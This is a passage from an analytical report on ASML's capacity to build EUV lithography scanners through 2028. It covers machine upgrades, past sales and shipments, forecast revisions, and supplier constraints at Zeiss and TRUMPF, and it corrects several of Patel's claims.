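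An upgrade can raise the speed of all 3800E scanners from 220 to 230 wafers per hour. AlphaSense's *ASML Holding NV Earnings* (2026), a summary of ASML's April call, describes such upgrades as consisting of software switches and qualification, the tests a fab runs before using a changed machine in production. Older scanners have had larger upgrades. Maas and colleagues list packages that raised the 3400 models from their original specifications of 112 and 135 wafers per hour to between 137 and 160.

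Upgrading one scanner adds little capacity, but hundreds are in use. Raising 23 machines from 220 to 230 wafers per hour adds as much capacity as one new 3800E. The earlier upgrade, from 195 to 220, added that much with only nine machines. ASML had finished most of those earlier upgrades by the middle of 2025, according to AllMind's *ASML Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025).

ASML reports upgrades together with servicing as its installed-base business, which brought in €8.2 billion in 2025. In July 2026 the company expected these sales to grow by more than 30 percent that year, and by October it expected growth of about 50 percent, to roughly €12.3 billion. In an interview reproduced in *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, attributed the higher sales mainly to upgrades. Customers like upgrades because they add capacity quickly without taking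 up more floor space, which was especially useful in 2026, when many fabs had run out of clean room (the dust-free space where the machines stand). A larger fleet also needs more servicing. Price increases don't contribute to the 2026 growth because they only start to affect sales in 2027.

Scanner upgrades matter more for AI chips than their size suggests. On the July call transcribed by Statementdog, Fouquet said new scanners were going to 2 nm and later to 1.4 nm, while many upgrades were for earlier nodes. Rubin uses a 3 nm process, so faster scanners in existing 3 nm fabs can directly increase Rubin production.

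Sales growth is a poor guide to capacity growth, though, because the €12.3 billion includes servicing and DUV upgrades, and ASML prices upgrades by their value to the customer. Fabs are also limited in how often they can upgrade, since a 3800E that already runs at 230 wafers an hour will need a new upgrade to go any faster. Fouquet said customers were asking for more upgrades, and ASML plans to release new ones in 2027 and 2028.

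### Why 30 percent more machines means 45 percent more capacity

On the same July call, Dassen said that ASML planned to ship 30 percent more low-NA scanners in 2027 than in 2026, and that these would add about 45 percent more wafer capacity than the 2026 shipments. The average scanner shipped in 2027 must therefore be about 1.12 times as fast as the average one shipped in 2026 (1.45 ÷ 1.30).

The mix of models accounts for nearly all of this. MarketBeat quotes Dassen as saying that about 20 percent of the 2026 machines were older D models and most of the rest were E models. For 2027 he expected hardly any Ds, a majority of Es and a "clear minority" of Fs. If that minority is a quarter, the average speeds are:

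- 2026: 20% × 160 + 80% × 230 = 216 wafers per hour
- 2027: 75% × 230 + 25% × 260 = 238 wafers per hour

The average machine is then 10 percent faster, so 30 percent more machines provide 43 percent more capacity. Of those 43 points, 30 come from the number of machines, about 8 from dropping the D model, and about 5 from the first F models. Some of the E models shipped in early 2026 ran at 220 wafers an hour instead of 230, which would bring the total increase to almost exactly 45 percent.

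The result doesn't depend much on dose. At 60 mJ/cm² every model is slower, but the 3800E is still 1.4 times as fast as the 3600D. The 45 percent doesn't include upgrades to older scanners. If ASML ships another 30 percent more machines in 2028 and all of them are F models, that year's shipments will add about 42 percent more capacity than those of 2027.

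## Step three: counting the scanners, past shipments and ASML's expansion plans

To estimate how many wafers EUV scanners can expose in total, we need to know how many machines ASML has delivered and how many more it will deliver each year. Past deliveries are fairly well known, but future ones are harder to predict. ASML's 2022 plan for the middle of the decade was about twice what it sold, and its forecasts for 2026 were too low.

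### EUV machines sold since 2010

ASML sold only a few EUV machines a year at first. Chipmakers used the 2010 pre-production model and its immediate successors mostly for research and developing their processes. Volume-production models began with the 3400 series in 2017. The table's sales figures for 2018 to 2025 come from ASML's annual reports, and the running total leaves out the early models.

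| Year | EUV machines sold | Of which High-NA | Low-NA total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2017 (production models) | about 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2018 | 18 | 0 | 28 |
| 2019 | 26 | 0 | 54 |
| 2020 | 31 | 0 | 85 |
| 2021 | 42 | 0 | 127 |
| 2022 | 40 | 0 | 167 |
| 2023 | 53 | 0 | 220 |
| 2024 | 44 | 2 | 262 |
| 2025 | 48 | about 5 | about 305 |
| 2026 (planned) | about 70 | 4 or 5 | about 370 |

The first row is inferred from Hofman's count of 127 of the latest machines at the end of 2021. Subtracting the four previous years' sales leaves 10.

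The split for 2025 is also an inference. In the interview reproduced in *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript*, Fouquet said that shipping about 65 machines in 2026 would be an increase of more than 50 percent over 2025. Those 65 are all low-NA, so ASML can't have sold many more than 43 low-NA machines in 2025, and the other five or so must have been High-NA. On the July call transcribed by Statementdog, Dassen said he expected four or five High-NA machines in 2026. That brings the 2026 total to about 70, which matches Patel's figure for annual output, so Patel was probably counting both kinds.

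A machine sold in one year may have left the factory the year before, because ASML records a sale only when it can book the revenue. The gap between shipments and sales was largest in 2022, when ASML shipped 54 machines by Maas and colleagues' count but recorded only 40 sales. Customers were in such a hurry that ASML shipped many machines before it had finished testing them, then completed the tests in the customers' fabs and booked the revenue afterwards. Sales therefore dipped in 2022 even though output reached a record, and some of the 53 machines sold in 2023 had shipped in 2022. Shipments are the better guide to how many machines ASML can build, while sales are closer to the number ready for use.

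### How many are working

By the table's count, ASML had sold about 305 low-NA production machines by the end of 2025. Few are likely to have been scrapped. According to ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its 2025 annual report, about 95 percent of the systems it sold in the past 30 years are still in use, and the EUV machines are much younger than most of those. Even if 5 percent of the low-NA machines were gone, about 290 would remain.

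If installation takes six months, about half of the machines from 2025, or roughly 20, also weren't working yet at the start of 2026. That leaves 270 to 285 working scanners, near the middle of Patel's range of 250 to 300. Some of these are in research lines. None should be in China, because US-led export restrictions bar ASML from selling EUV machines there.

### What became of the 2022 plan

At the peak of the 2021 and 2022 chip shortage, ASML's factories could meet only about half of demand, according to van Gerven (2026), in *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*. In November 2022 the company told investors that it wanted to be able to build 90 low-NA EUV machines and 600 DUV machines a year by 2025 or 2026, and 20 High-NA machines a year by 2027 or 2028. SemiAnalysis doubted at the time that ASML could ship so many, or that customers would want them.

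ASML sold about 43 low-NA machines in 2025, less than half of the 90 in its expansion plans. The 65 planned for 2026 would still fall well short, and High-NA output would have to quadruple to reach 20 by 2028.

The sales record strongly suggests that demand, not supply, limited ASML's EUV sales. ASML shipped 54 EUV machines in 2022 but sold only 44 in 2024. If its factory or suppliers had been the limit, output should have stayed level or risen, since they had already delivered 54 in a year. In the same months that ASML announced its plan, SemiAnalysis was reporting cuts in chipmakers' spending and idle capacity at TSMC's 7 nm fabs. Some customers were still holding back in 2025, according to the *Strategic report*. In the same report, Fouquet says that ASML at first thought AI would raise demand from only a limited group of customers, and that it saw the demand spread more widely only at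 the end of the year.

Faster machines don't explain the shortfall, because ASML's plan already allowed for them. The company was aiming for five times the EUV capacity of 2020. Going from 31 machines a year to 90 would multiply capacity by only 2.9, so it must have expected each machine to be about 1.7 times as productive. In 2025 it sold 1.4 times as many low-NA machines as in 2020. Even if all of them had been 3800Es, which process 220 wafers per hour compared with 135 for the 3400C, the capacity sold would have been only 2.3 times that of 2020.

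The 2022 plan still affected what ASML could do later. Van Gerven describes it as an expansion that ASML could activate when needed, and he found the company doing so in the spring of 2026. On the July call, Dassen said that ASML and its suppliers had invested heavily in items with long lead times, and that the job now was to get the most out of those investments.

ASML's growth in 2026 and 2027 looks easier than it would have been without earlier preparation. In 2022 the company set out to prepare capacity for 90 low-NA machines a year, and it plans to make about 85 in 2027. Only the 110 it is considering for 2028 would exceed that target. Output may double between 2025 and 2027, but that would be weak evidence of how fast ASML could expand once it has used up the capacity it prepared earlier.

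The years of weak demand also left fabs with fewer scanners. If low-NA shipments had risen steadily from 54 in 2022 to 66, 78 and then 90 in 2025, ASML would have delivered 234 machines over the last three of those years. It actually sold about 138. With the steady rise, the fleet at the start of 2026 would have been larger by about 95 machines, or almost a third. Much of the shortage that chipmakers now complain of exists because they chose to buy fewer machines than ASML could have built.

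### The forecasts of 2026

In January 2026, ASML (2026) forecast sales of at least €34 billion for the year, which at the low end would have been only 4 percent more than in 2025. By October it expected €44 billion to €45 billion, an increase of about 36 percent. Its plans for low-NA machines rose as well:

| Date of forecast | Sales in 2026 | Low-NA in 2026 | Low-NA in 2027 | Low-NA in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
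| April | €36–40 billion | at least 60 | at least 80 | – |
| July | €43–45 billion | about 65 | about 85 | perhaps 110 |
| October | €44–45 billion | about 65 | about 85, not enough to meet demand | 110 or more |

The April plan is in MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Van Gerven reports that Fouquet also told shareholders that month that ASML would avoid becoming the industry's bottleneck "by all possible means".

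In July ASML announced a 30 percent capacity increase for 2027 and said it was investigating another 30 percent for 2028. An analyst asked whether 85 machines was the most its suppliers could support in 2027. Dassen replied that 85 currently balanced what customers were asking for with what ASML had asked of itself and its suppliers, and that ASML would try to do more if customers needed more. Fouquet said there was capacity to meet demand, but that demand hadn't settled, even for 2027. The announcement seems to have calmed investors. *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears* (Sterling and Vifflin, 2026), a Reuters report, quotes an analyst who thought that easing the lithography constraint would also help other equipment makers.

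Three months later Fouquet said the two increases would not be enough. His customers expected their own supply of chips to fall short of demand until at least 2028, and they were speeding up their plans and announcing new fabs. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that ASML was looking for ways to exceed its announced capacity. Fouquet said it was looking "especially in 2028 and beyond", which suggests he saw less room to raise the 2027 figure. Insider Monkey's *ASML Eyes 110+ EUV Tools in 2028 as AI Chip Demand Accelerates* cites JPMorgan analysts who understood from a meeting with Dassen that ASML was examining how to build more than 110 EUV machines in 2028. The company plans to update its longer-term forecasts at an investor day on June 10, 2027.

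By July, customers had ordered nearly all the low-NA machines that ASML planned to build in 2027. ASML also had a significant number of orders for 2028. Dassen said it did not have 110, but was preparing without waiting for them. Customers normally wait more than a year for an EUV machine, according to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*, and Dassen called it "rare" to have so many orders two years ahead.

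The last shortage is a reason to be careful with such signals, because ASML could meet only half of demand then, but its EUV sales fell two years later. Chipmakers who fear a shortage have a reason to ask for machines early and in large numbers. But this time, both logic and memory makers are signing long-term agreements with their own customers, which makes it riskier for them to cancel. They are also accepting higher prices. Hsiao (2026), in *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint*, reported in July that ASML was planning increases despite resistance from TSMC, and by October Dassen said ASML had finished the price talks with its main customers. Chipmakers that only wanted to hold a place in the queue would probably have resisted harder.

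One large new customer, the Terafab chip plant that Elon Musk is building in Texas, is less certain. Dassen told reporters that the expansion takes account of it. If Terafab were late, other chipmakers would presumably buy the machines meant for it while the shortage lasted.

### What the plan does to the fleet

If ASML ships 65, 85 and 110 low-NA machines in the three years, and fabs retire none, the fleet grows like this:

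| End of year | Low-NA machines delivered | Growth | If shipments stayed at 65 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 305 | | 305 | |
| 2026 | 370 | 21% | 370 | 21% |
| 2027 | 455 | 23% | 435 | 18% |
| 2028 | 565 | 24% | 500 | 15% |

Raising yearly shipments by 30 percent twice therefore lifts the fleet's growth rate only slightly, from 21 to 24 percent, but without those increases the rate would fall to 15 percent. By the end of 2028, fabs would have 13 percent more machines under the plan than if shipments had stayed at 65 a year. The difference in capacity would be larger because the later machines are faster, but some machines shipped in 2028 won't start production until 2029.

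If ASML shipped 130 machines in 2028 instead of 110, the fleet at the end of that year would be less than 4 percent larger. Extra machines in 2027 would be more useful to chipmakers than the same number in 2028 because they would start work a year earlier, but ASML has less time to increase its 2027 output.

### More machines from the same buildings

All the increases announced in July rely on ASML's existing buildings. It assembles and tests each scanner in a bay of its clean room, which the company calls a cabin, and a bay can't take a new machine until the previous one has left. The number of machines it can build is therefore:

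**Machines per year = number of bays × 52 ÷ weeks per machine**

ASML is working on both terms. TNW reports that a machine used to take about 22 weeks from the start of production to shipping, and that ASML is trying to cut this to 15 or 16. One bay turns out 2.4 machines a year at 22 weeks each and 3.4 at 15.5 weeks, an increase of 42 percent.

Two increases of 30 percent multiply output by 1.69. The shorter cycle could supply a factor of 1.42, so ASML would need about 19 percent more bays to supply the rest. It plans to get them by moving prototypes and research machines out of bays that could be used for production. ASML has to put those machines somewhere else, because it needs them to develop its next models.

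The calculation assumes that the 65 machines of 2026 take an average of 22 weeks each. Dassen gave that as the figure from a few quarters before July, so many of the machines may have taken less time. In that case, the total of 65 already includes some of the gain from a shorter cycle, and ASML will need to add more bays than calculated to reach 110.

Part of the time saved comes from less testing. ASML tests each machine twice, at its own factory and at the customer's fab. Dassen said that ASML could cut back the factory tests without lowering quality, and that customers were open to this. Customers would get their machines earlier, but repairing a fault found only at the fab takes up clean-room space and delays production. Installation could therefore take longer, offsetting some of the weeks saved at the factory. In that case shipments would rise faster than the number of working scanners,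 much as they ran ahead of sales in 2022.

ASML also needs enough people to install the machines. Its customer support staff of around 10,000 handle new deliveries and look after the existing fleet. Fouquet said the installation teams, the suppliers and the factory were among the reasons ASML could raise its output in 2026. If ASML ships 85 low-NA machines in 2027, it will have to install about twice as many as in 2025, while the same staff service a growing fleet and fit more upgrades.

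ASML raises its output a little every quarter, so its annual total understates how fast it is producing by the end of the year. Sales, excluding service and upgrades, give a rough idea of that pace. They were €6.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and €6.6 billion in the second, based on ASML's July results (ASML, 2026). They rose to €8.4 billion in the third quarter, and ASML's October forecast implies about €11 billion for the fourth, or 34 percent of the year's total. If ASML delivered its low-NA machines in the same pattern, 22 of the 65 would fall in the fourth quarter, a rate of almost 90 a year.

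The true rate is probably lower. ASML sold few DUV immersion machines in the first half because in 2025 it had told Zeiss to prepare for much weaker demand, so sales in the later quarters are inflated by catching up. EUV machines also sold for more on average in the second half, when ASML was shipping fewer of the older model. Still, ASML seems likely to enter 2027 building scanners at close to the rate its plan for that year requires. That would make the forecast of 85 machines fairly safe if suppliers can keep up.

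The increase to 110 is less certain, and further growth by the same methods gets harder. ASML can clear a prototype out of a bay only once, and each week it cuts from the assembly cycle leaves fewer to cut, so eventually it needs more floor space.

To add space, ASML began building a second large campus, in Eindhoven near its Veldhoven headquarters, on September 8, 2026, Xinhua reports. In a 2024 letter of intent, the company and the city described room for up to 20,000 employees there; ASML now has about 44,000 worldwide. The campus could eventually increase output substantially, but Dassen said in July that it would start to contribute only after 2028 and that none of the machines in the current plans depend on it.

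## The suppliers behind the scanner: mirrors, lasers, light sources and stages

ASML can finish only as many scanners as it has parts for, and it buys each of the hardest parts from a single supplier. A scanner has four main components: the optics, the light source, the reticle stage that carries the mask, and the wafer stage. Zeiss makes the optics at two sites in Germany. ASML builds the light source in San Diego around a laser from TRUMPF. Much of the rest comes from Dutch engineering firms and ASML's own plants.

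In its annual report for 2025, ASML tells investors that Zeiss's capacity limits the number of systems ASML can produce. If Zeiss had to stop production for long, ASML says it "would effectively cease to be able to conduct" its business (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output*, 2026).

### How the mirrors work

Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the scanner works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors instead of lenses. A newsletter on technology supply chains, Frontier | Winston (2026), in *ASML*, counts about eleven reflections between the source and the wafer. Each mirror returns at most 70 percent of the light that hits it, and the losses multiply:

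**0.70¹¹ ≈ 0.02**

The mirrors deliver at most 2 percent of the light to the wafer, and other losses reduce that further. Small improvements in the mirrors therefore make a large difference. If every mirror reflected 71 percent of the light instead of 70, the wafer would get 17 percent more light.

Bare metal or glass reflects almost no EUV light that hits it head-on, so Zeiss coats each mirror with up to 100 alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick. One layer reflects only about 1 percent of the light, but the reflections add up if their waves align. This requires light from each pair of layers to travel exactly one wavelength further than light from the pair above. The light crosses each pair twice, on the way in and on the way out, so a pair must be about half the 13.5 nm wavelength thick, or roughly 7 nm. If the layers are slightly too thick, the mirror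 works best at a longer wavelength and reflects less of the 13.5 nm light.

The surface under the coating also has to be extremely smooth. A bump 1 nm high shortens the light's path by 2 nm, which is 15 percent of a wavelength and enough to blur the image. ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* describes its largest EUV mirrors as smooth to tens of picometres (thousandths of a nanometre), less than the width of an atom. Zeiss says that if a mirror were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a tenth of a millimetre. On a mirror half a metre across, that would be about 60 picometres, which is consistent with ASML's figure.

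### Why a mirror takes months to make

A mirror starts as a block of special glass or glass-ceramic that barely expands when it warms up. The mirrors heat up because they absorb at least 30 percent of the light that reaches them. A 10-centimetre block of ordinary glass would expand by several hundred nanometres for every degree of warming. Schott in Germany and Corning in the United States make low-expansion materials.

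Zeiss grinds and polishes the block to nearly the right shape. It makes the last corrections with ion beam figuring, in which a beam of charged atoms knocks material off the high spots almost atom by atom. The work is slow because each correction has to be tiny and engineers have to measure the whole surface again to check it. Zeiss then coats the mirror, mounts it in a frame and aligns it with the others. A standard EUV mirror takes months, and one of the larger High-NA mirrors takes around a year.

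Zeiss can't buy the measuring equipment ready-made. Peter Kürz, who ran Zeiss's High-NA business, says in Wiley Industry News' *High-NA-EUV for global microchip production* that the technology for it didn't exist, so Zeiss and ASML had to develop it. The vacuum chamber for testing High-NA mirrors measures 5 by 10 metres, weighs more than 150 tons and has over 100,000 parts. To make more mirrors, Zeiss needs more of this equipment and more floor space.

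High-NA optics use up far more of both. Zeiss's *High-NA-EUV* lists more than 40,000 parts and a weight of about 12 tons for the projection optics, which form the image on the wafer. Tom's Hardware reports that they have seven times the weight and volume of the standard version. Since ASML is selling far fewer High-NA machines than it planned for in 2022, Zeiss might be able to use some of the spare room for standard optics, though the large test chambers would probably be less useful.

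Only Zeiss sells optics for EUV production scanners. According to PCIM's *New technology for global microchip production*, the High-NA optics took a quarter of a century of research, more than 2,000 Zeiss patents and the work of around 1,200 partners. Nikon and Canon make excellent lenses for their own DUV scanners, but for EUV they would have to develop ways to coat, figure and measure mirrors in mass production while Zeiss continued to improve its own methods.

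### Some corrections to Patel's account

Patel described the optics from memory in his interview and got several details wrong. He said the coating was made of molybdenum and ruthenium, but it is made of molybdenum and silicon. He may have been thinking of the thin ruthenium cap that often protects the top of an EUV coating.

Patel also thought that each scanner had 18 mirrors, but with that many, too little light would reach the wafer. One of the mirrors, the collector, is inside the light source, so the light would reflect off 17 more after leaving it. If each mirror reflects 70 percent of the light, only 0.23 percent remains after 17 reflections. A 250-watt source would then deliver at most 0.6 watts to the wafer, whereas the published speeds of the 3400C imply about 1.5 watts. A count of about eleven mirrors is consistent with those speeds. At that count, Zeiss needs to make about 700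 mirrors a year for 65 scanners, rather than the almost 1,200 that Patel's count implies.

Patel guessed that fewer than 1,000 people at Zeiss work on EUV, which also looks too low. The Zeiss group has about 47,400 employees and annual revenue of almost €12 billion, or roughly €250,000 per employee. ASML spent €4.41 billion at Zeiss's semiconductor division, Zeiss SMT, in 2025. If only half of that was for EUV, a staff of 1,000 would bring in €2.2 million each, about nine times the group average. Patel's number may be more accurate for the specialists who shape and measure the mirrors, who are the hardest to replace.

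His claim that Zeiss hasn't tried to expand is the most important one to correct, because Zeiss has been building since 2022.

### Zeiss's new buildings, and who pays for them

Zeiss is adding about 25,000 square metres for production and related work at its Oberkochen headquarters (ZEISS, 2026). Construction began in May 2022. Staff moved into the first new building in July 2026, but it contains offices, so it doesn't directly increase mirror production. The other buildings will open in stages, and Zeiss hasn't said how many more optical systems they will let it make.

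ZEISS is also building a factory at the second site, Wetzlar, with space to make, coat and assemble optics. It broke ground there in spring 2023 and finished the shell in June 2024 (ZEISS, 2024). Two years later, the factory was still under construction, so it will have taken more than three years to go from groundbreaking to production, plus planning time. If ZEISS decided today to build another factory, it would be unlikely to get any mirrors from it before 2030.

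Most of the extra optics for 2027 and 2028 must therefore come from existing factories and buildings already under construction. Zeiss has delivered more than 300 EUV optical systems so far. ASML plans 260 more low-NA machines from 2026 through 2028, so Zeiss would have to produce nearly as many systems in those three years as it has delivered to date.

ASML is paying for much of the expansion. It bought 24.9 percent of Zeiss SMT in 2016, mainly to get the High-NA optics developed, but Zeiss kept control. According to Tom's Hardware, Zeiss SMT owed ASML €1.91 billion in loans at the end of 2025, up from €1.44 billion a year earlier, and ASML had paid another €1.19 billion in advance for optics. The loans and advance payments together equal about 70 percent of what ASML spent on Zeiss products in 2025.

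Since May 2025, ASML's loans to Zeiss for factories and equipment have carried no interest, and Zeiss has seven or fifteen years to repay them. The instalments vary with Zeiss's revenue, so it would repay more slowly if orders fell. ASML has therefore taken on part of the risk of building too much capacity.

ASML's spending at Zeiss is a poor measure of how many scanners Zeiss can support. It rose 32 percent between 2023 and 2025, from €3.33 billion to €4.41 billion, while ASML's EUV sales fell from 53 machines to 48. Much of the increase probably came from costlier High-NA optics, higher prices and parts for machines that ASML sold later.

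### What happened to the immersion lenses

ASML has already run short of optics for DUV machines once in the current boom. In 2025 the company expected demand for immersion scanners to fall sharply and told Zeiss to prepare for this. Then chipmakers, especially DRAM makers, started adding capacity as fast as they could. Each immersion scanner needs a column of lenses that is more than 1.2 metres tall and weighs over a ton, and Zeiss was making too few of them. As a result, ASML's immersion sales were low in the first half of 2026.

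On the July call transcribed by Statementdog, Dassen said that ASML had been working with its suppliers to speed up production again. He expected ASML to ship about 130 immersion machines in 2026, about the same as in 2025. The company could therefore recover its earlier volume within the year but not exceed it, while its memory customers were raising their spending on its machines by more than 75 percent. ASML now plans to raise that number of machines by 30 percent in 2027 and perhaps another 30 percent in 2028, to about 170 and then 220.

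This happened with a mature product. Zeiss already had the buildings, equipment and skilled workers to make the lenses, and it still needed at least two quarters to return to its old rate. Raising output of EUV optics above any earlier level should take longer. More factory space wouldn't have prevented the shortage, though, because ASML's forecast was wrong.

The episode also affects AI chips directly, because most layers of a 3 nm chip still use DUV. A fab that gets its EUV scanners on time can still have to wait for immersion DUV machines.

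### How the light source works

No ordinary lamp or laser can supply enough 13.5 nm light, so the scanner makes it from tin. *Trumpf and the Laser Inside Every EUV Machine* (Frontier | Winston, 2026) describes how a nozzle shoots droplets of molten tin, each about 30 micrometres across, into a vacuum chamber. Older machines use 50,000 droplets a second and the newest 60,000.

A laser hits each droplet twice. A weak first pulse flattens it into a disc, which absorbs the main pulse better than a ball would. The main pulse heats the tin to around 220,000 degrees Celsius, turning it into a plasma (a gas of charged particles) that gives off light at 13.5 nm. A curved collector mirror, also from Zeiss, gathers some of this light and sends it into the scanner. Patel mentions three pulses, and may have had a newer design in mind.

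The EUV source wastes almost all the energy it uses. It draws about a megawatt of electricity, its laser puts 40 kilowatts onto the tin, and about 600 watts of EUV light come out. That output is 1.5 percent of the laser's power and 0.06 percent of the electrical power.

Dividing the EUV power by the number of droplets shows how ASML plans to get more light:

- Current source: 600 watts ÷ 60,000 droplets per second = 10 millijoules per droplet
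- Planned source: 1,000 watts ÷ 100,000 droplets per second = 10 millijoules per droplet

The figure of 100,000 comes from Evertiq. The new source therefore produces more light by hitting more droplets, not by getting more light from each one. The laser will need about two thirds more power unless a larger share of its energy is converted to EUV.

At 60,000 droplets a second, a source running all day uses about half a kilogram of tin. Some of it lands on the collector, which reflects less and less light until the fab has to replace it. Zeiss therefore has to make collectors for the growing number of machines in use as well as for new ones.

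### TRUMPF's laser

TRUMPF has been the only supplier of the laser since 2005. That year, Cymer, a San Diego company that made light sources for DUV scanners, asked TRUMPF for a more powerful pulsed laser than any that existed. Peter Leibinger, who ran TRUMPF's laser business, gave the project a 5 percent chance of commercial success but approved it. ASML became TRUMPF's direct customer when it bought Cymer in 2013.

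The laser is a chain of amplifiers. Two small lasers produce infrared pulses of a few watts, a preamplifier raises them to about 100 watts, and four large amplifiers bring them to 40 kilowatts. Each amplifier is a tube of carbon dioxide mixed with nitrogen and helium. Radio waves excite the gas, which passes its energy to the beam, and fans drive the gas round a loop to carry away the heat. The beam enters and leaves through windows of synthetic diamond, which absorbs very little light and conducts heat well. The American company II-VI makes the windows and had to expand its own production for TRUMPF in 2018.

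The hardest problem was that the tin plasma reflects part of the beam back into the laser, where the amplifiers strengthen it, using up energy meant for the next pulse. TRUMPF developed a module that blocks these reflections, which roughly doubled the EUV light from each shot.

One laser has 450,000 parts and weighs more than 10 tonnes, but TRUMPF assembles it in about ten weeks. The number in assembly at any one time is:

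**Lasers in assembly = lasers per year × weeks per laser ÷ 52**

TRUMPF needs space for 12 or 13 lasers to supply 65 scanners a year, and would need space for 25 to supply 130. That expansion doesn't look very difficult. The 34,000-square-metre building TRUMPF put up for its EUV lasers in 2015 cost €70 million, about a quarter of what a single EUV scanner costs now.

TRUMPF should also find it easier than Zeiss to recruit workers. Orders for its other machines have been weak, and the group's workforce shrank from 19,000 in mid-2024 to about 17,000 in mid-2026, but it is now hiring for its chip business. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Ausbildung bei Trumpf in Ditzingen* (2026) reports about 150 new jobs at headquarters by mid-2027, and Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen's *Bericht* (2026) reported in November that TRUMPF would create more than 200 for its chip business. The two figures may overlap. For comparison,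 TRUMPF's EUV subsidiary had about 350 people in 2017.

TRUMPF reportedly told Reuters in 2026 that it could meet ASML's EUV demand for three years. It was presumably referring to the demand that ASML has forecast, so the statement is good evidence that lasers won't delay ASML's current plan, but weak evidence that they wouldn't delay a much larger one.

Switching to a new model is a bigger worry. TRUMPF (2025) announced in October 2025 that it had successfully tested its next laser for the first time and would start series production in 2026. The new laser weighs more than 20 tonnes, twice as much as the current one, and probably takes more space and work to build. If TRUMPF has to make both models at once, its laser output could grow more slowly than its workforce.

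A second supplier probably could not help in time. The laser came out of more than 40 years of research at TRUMPF, over 20 of them with ASML (Kuo, 2026, *Trumpf builds EUV moat with 40 years of chip tech*). Gigaphoton, a Japanese company that competes with Cymer in DUV light sources, developed its own EUV source, but no production scanner uses it.

The rest of the source, including the parts that produce the droplets and the chamber where the laser hits them, comes from the former Cymer factory in San Diego. ASML owns the factory and can decide to expand it without persuading another company. The same goes for many smaller modules that ASML makes itself.

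### Stages, frames and other modules

During an exposure, the mask and the wafer move in opposite directions while a narrow band of light sweeps across both. They have to stay aligned to within about a nanometre while moving at high speed. Patel puts their acceleration at nine g, or nine times that of a falling object.

We can check this using the speeds worked out earlier. At 30 mJ/cm², a 3800E exposes each field in about 0.086 seconds. The wafer moves 33 millimetres in that time, at about 0.4 metres per second. The optics shrink the mask's image fourfold, so the mask has to move four times as fast, at about 1.5 metres per second, and then reverse for the next field. Even if the scanner spent its entire overhead of 7.4 seconds per wafer on the 96 reversals, the mask would need an average acceleration of 4 g. The overhead also includes changing and aligning wafers, which leaves less time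 for the reversals, so 9 g is believable for the reticle stage. The wafer stage moves a quarter as fast and probably needs much less.

ASML makes the reticle stage at its plant in Wilton, Connecticut (Patel says Wilmington). The wafer stage comes from Europe. VDL, an industrial group based in Eindhoven, makes frames, vacuum chambers and the robots that move wafers in and out of the machine. VDL has to machine these large parts precisely and keep them extremely clean. Other precision engineering companies know the methods, though, so ASML could probably bring in a second manufacturer for a frame much sooner than for a mirror.

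The supply of materials could be more fragile. The motors in the stages use strong magnets that contain rare earth elements. China restricted exports of some of these elements in 2025, then suspended the new rules until November 10, 2026 under a trade agreement with the United States. ASML had started preparing in early 2024, with magnets as its main concern, and by the end of 2025 it had seen no significant effect on customers. A magnet shortage could still stop production even if every factory had enough space and staff.

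In January 2022 a fire damaged part of ASML's Berlin plant, which makes the clamps that hold wafers in EUV scanners, but ASML's EUV shipments still reached a record that year. One accident is weak evidence, but it suggests that ASML can work around a problem with a small module much more easily than it could replace Zeiss.

### What would run out first

Suppose ASML tried to double its low-NA output from 65 machines a year to 130. The known production times point to the optics as the first limit:

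| Part | Maker | Time to make one | Expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard EUV mirror | Zeiss | months | new buildings at Oberkochen and Wetzlar, begun in 2022 and 2023 |
| High-NA EUV mirror | Zeiss | about a year | same buildings |
| Laser | TRUMPF | about ten weeks | 150 to 200 or more new jobs |
| Complete scanner | ASML | 22 weeks, falling to 15 or 16 | faster assembly; new campus after 2028 |

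If a standard mirror takes six months to make, which is a guess consistent with "months", Zeiss needs about 360 in production at any time to supply 65 scanners a year. For 130 scanners, it would need more than 700 in production at once, and enough polishing machines, ion beams, coating chambers and measuring equipment to handle them. It would also have to train people for work that takes years to learn. Zeiss could meet part of the increase by making each mirror in less time, as ASML is doing with its scanners. But polishing can't be rushed the way testing can, because a mirror that is slightly wrong is useless.

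New optics capacity also takes more than a year and a half to lead to extra chips, even if Zeiss already has the building and equipment. A mirror spends about six months in Zeiss's factory, and the scanner then spends about four months at ASML. Installation takes about another six months, and the first wafers take three months to go through the fab.

Zeiss began its current buildings around the time of ASML's 2022 expansion plan. Once they are finished, and with fewer High-NA machines than planned, ASML might still be able to double its output to 130 standard machines a year around the end of the decade. The 110 machines it is considering for 2028 would already take it most of the way. A second doubling, to 260, would almost certainly need factories that Zeiss hasn't started to build.

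An unexpected shortage of a cheaper part could limit scanner production before the mirrors do. ASML has thousands of direct suppliers, and Zeiss and TRUMPF have their own, such as the makers of low-expansion glass and diamond windows. Shortages like these are hard to predict, but ASML and its customers could usually pay to fix them within months, whereas a mirror shortage would take much longer to fix even with more money.

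ASML could make up for some missing mirrors by using better lasers to send more light through each set. A 1,000-watt source would let the same optics expose many more wafers, but the mirrors would have to withstand more heat. The first mirror after the source would absorb at least 300 watts instead of 180, and its surface would still have to keep its shape to within a fraction of an atom's width.

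## How fast toolmaking could grow if demand were almost unlimited

Patel gives two reasons why ASML isn't preparing to build several hundred scanners a year. First, toolmakers remember earlier busts and doubt that AI demand will grow as much as AI developers expect. Second, even a toolmaker that wants to expand has to wait for complex parts, scarce specialists and long tests. In a takeoff, a few large contracts could overcome toolmakers' caution within weeks, but adding buildings, machines and trained people would take much longer.

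### How caution adds up along the supply chain

Patel describes a chain of companies that each prepare for less than their customers want. Nvidia is less convinced of the demand than OpenAI and Anthropic are, so it builds slightly less computing power than they need. Its suppliers make further cuts, and some prepare for only half of what they are asked for.

Even small cuts multiply. An order from an AI developer passes through Nvidia, TSMC and ASML before it reaches Zeiss. If all four companies prepare for 80 percent of the increase that their customer wants, the result is:

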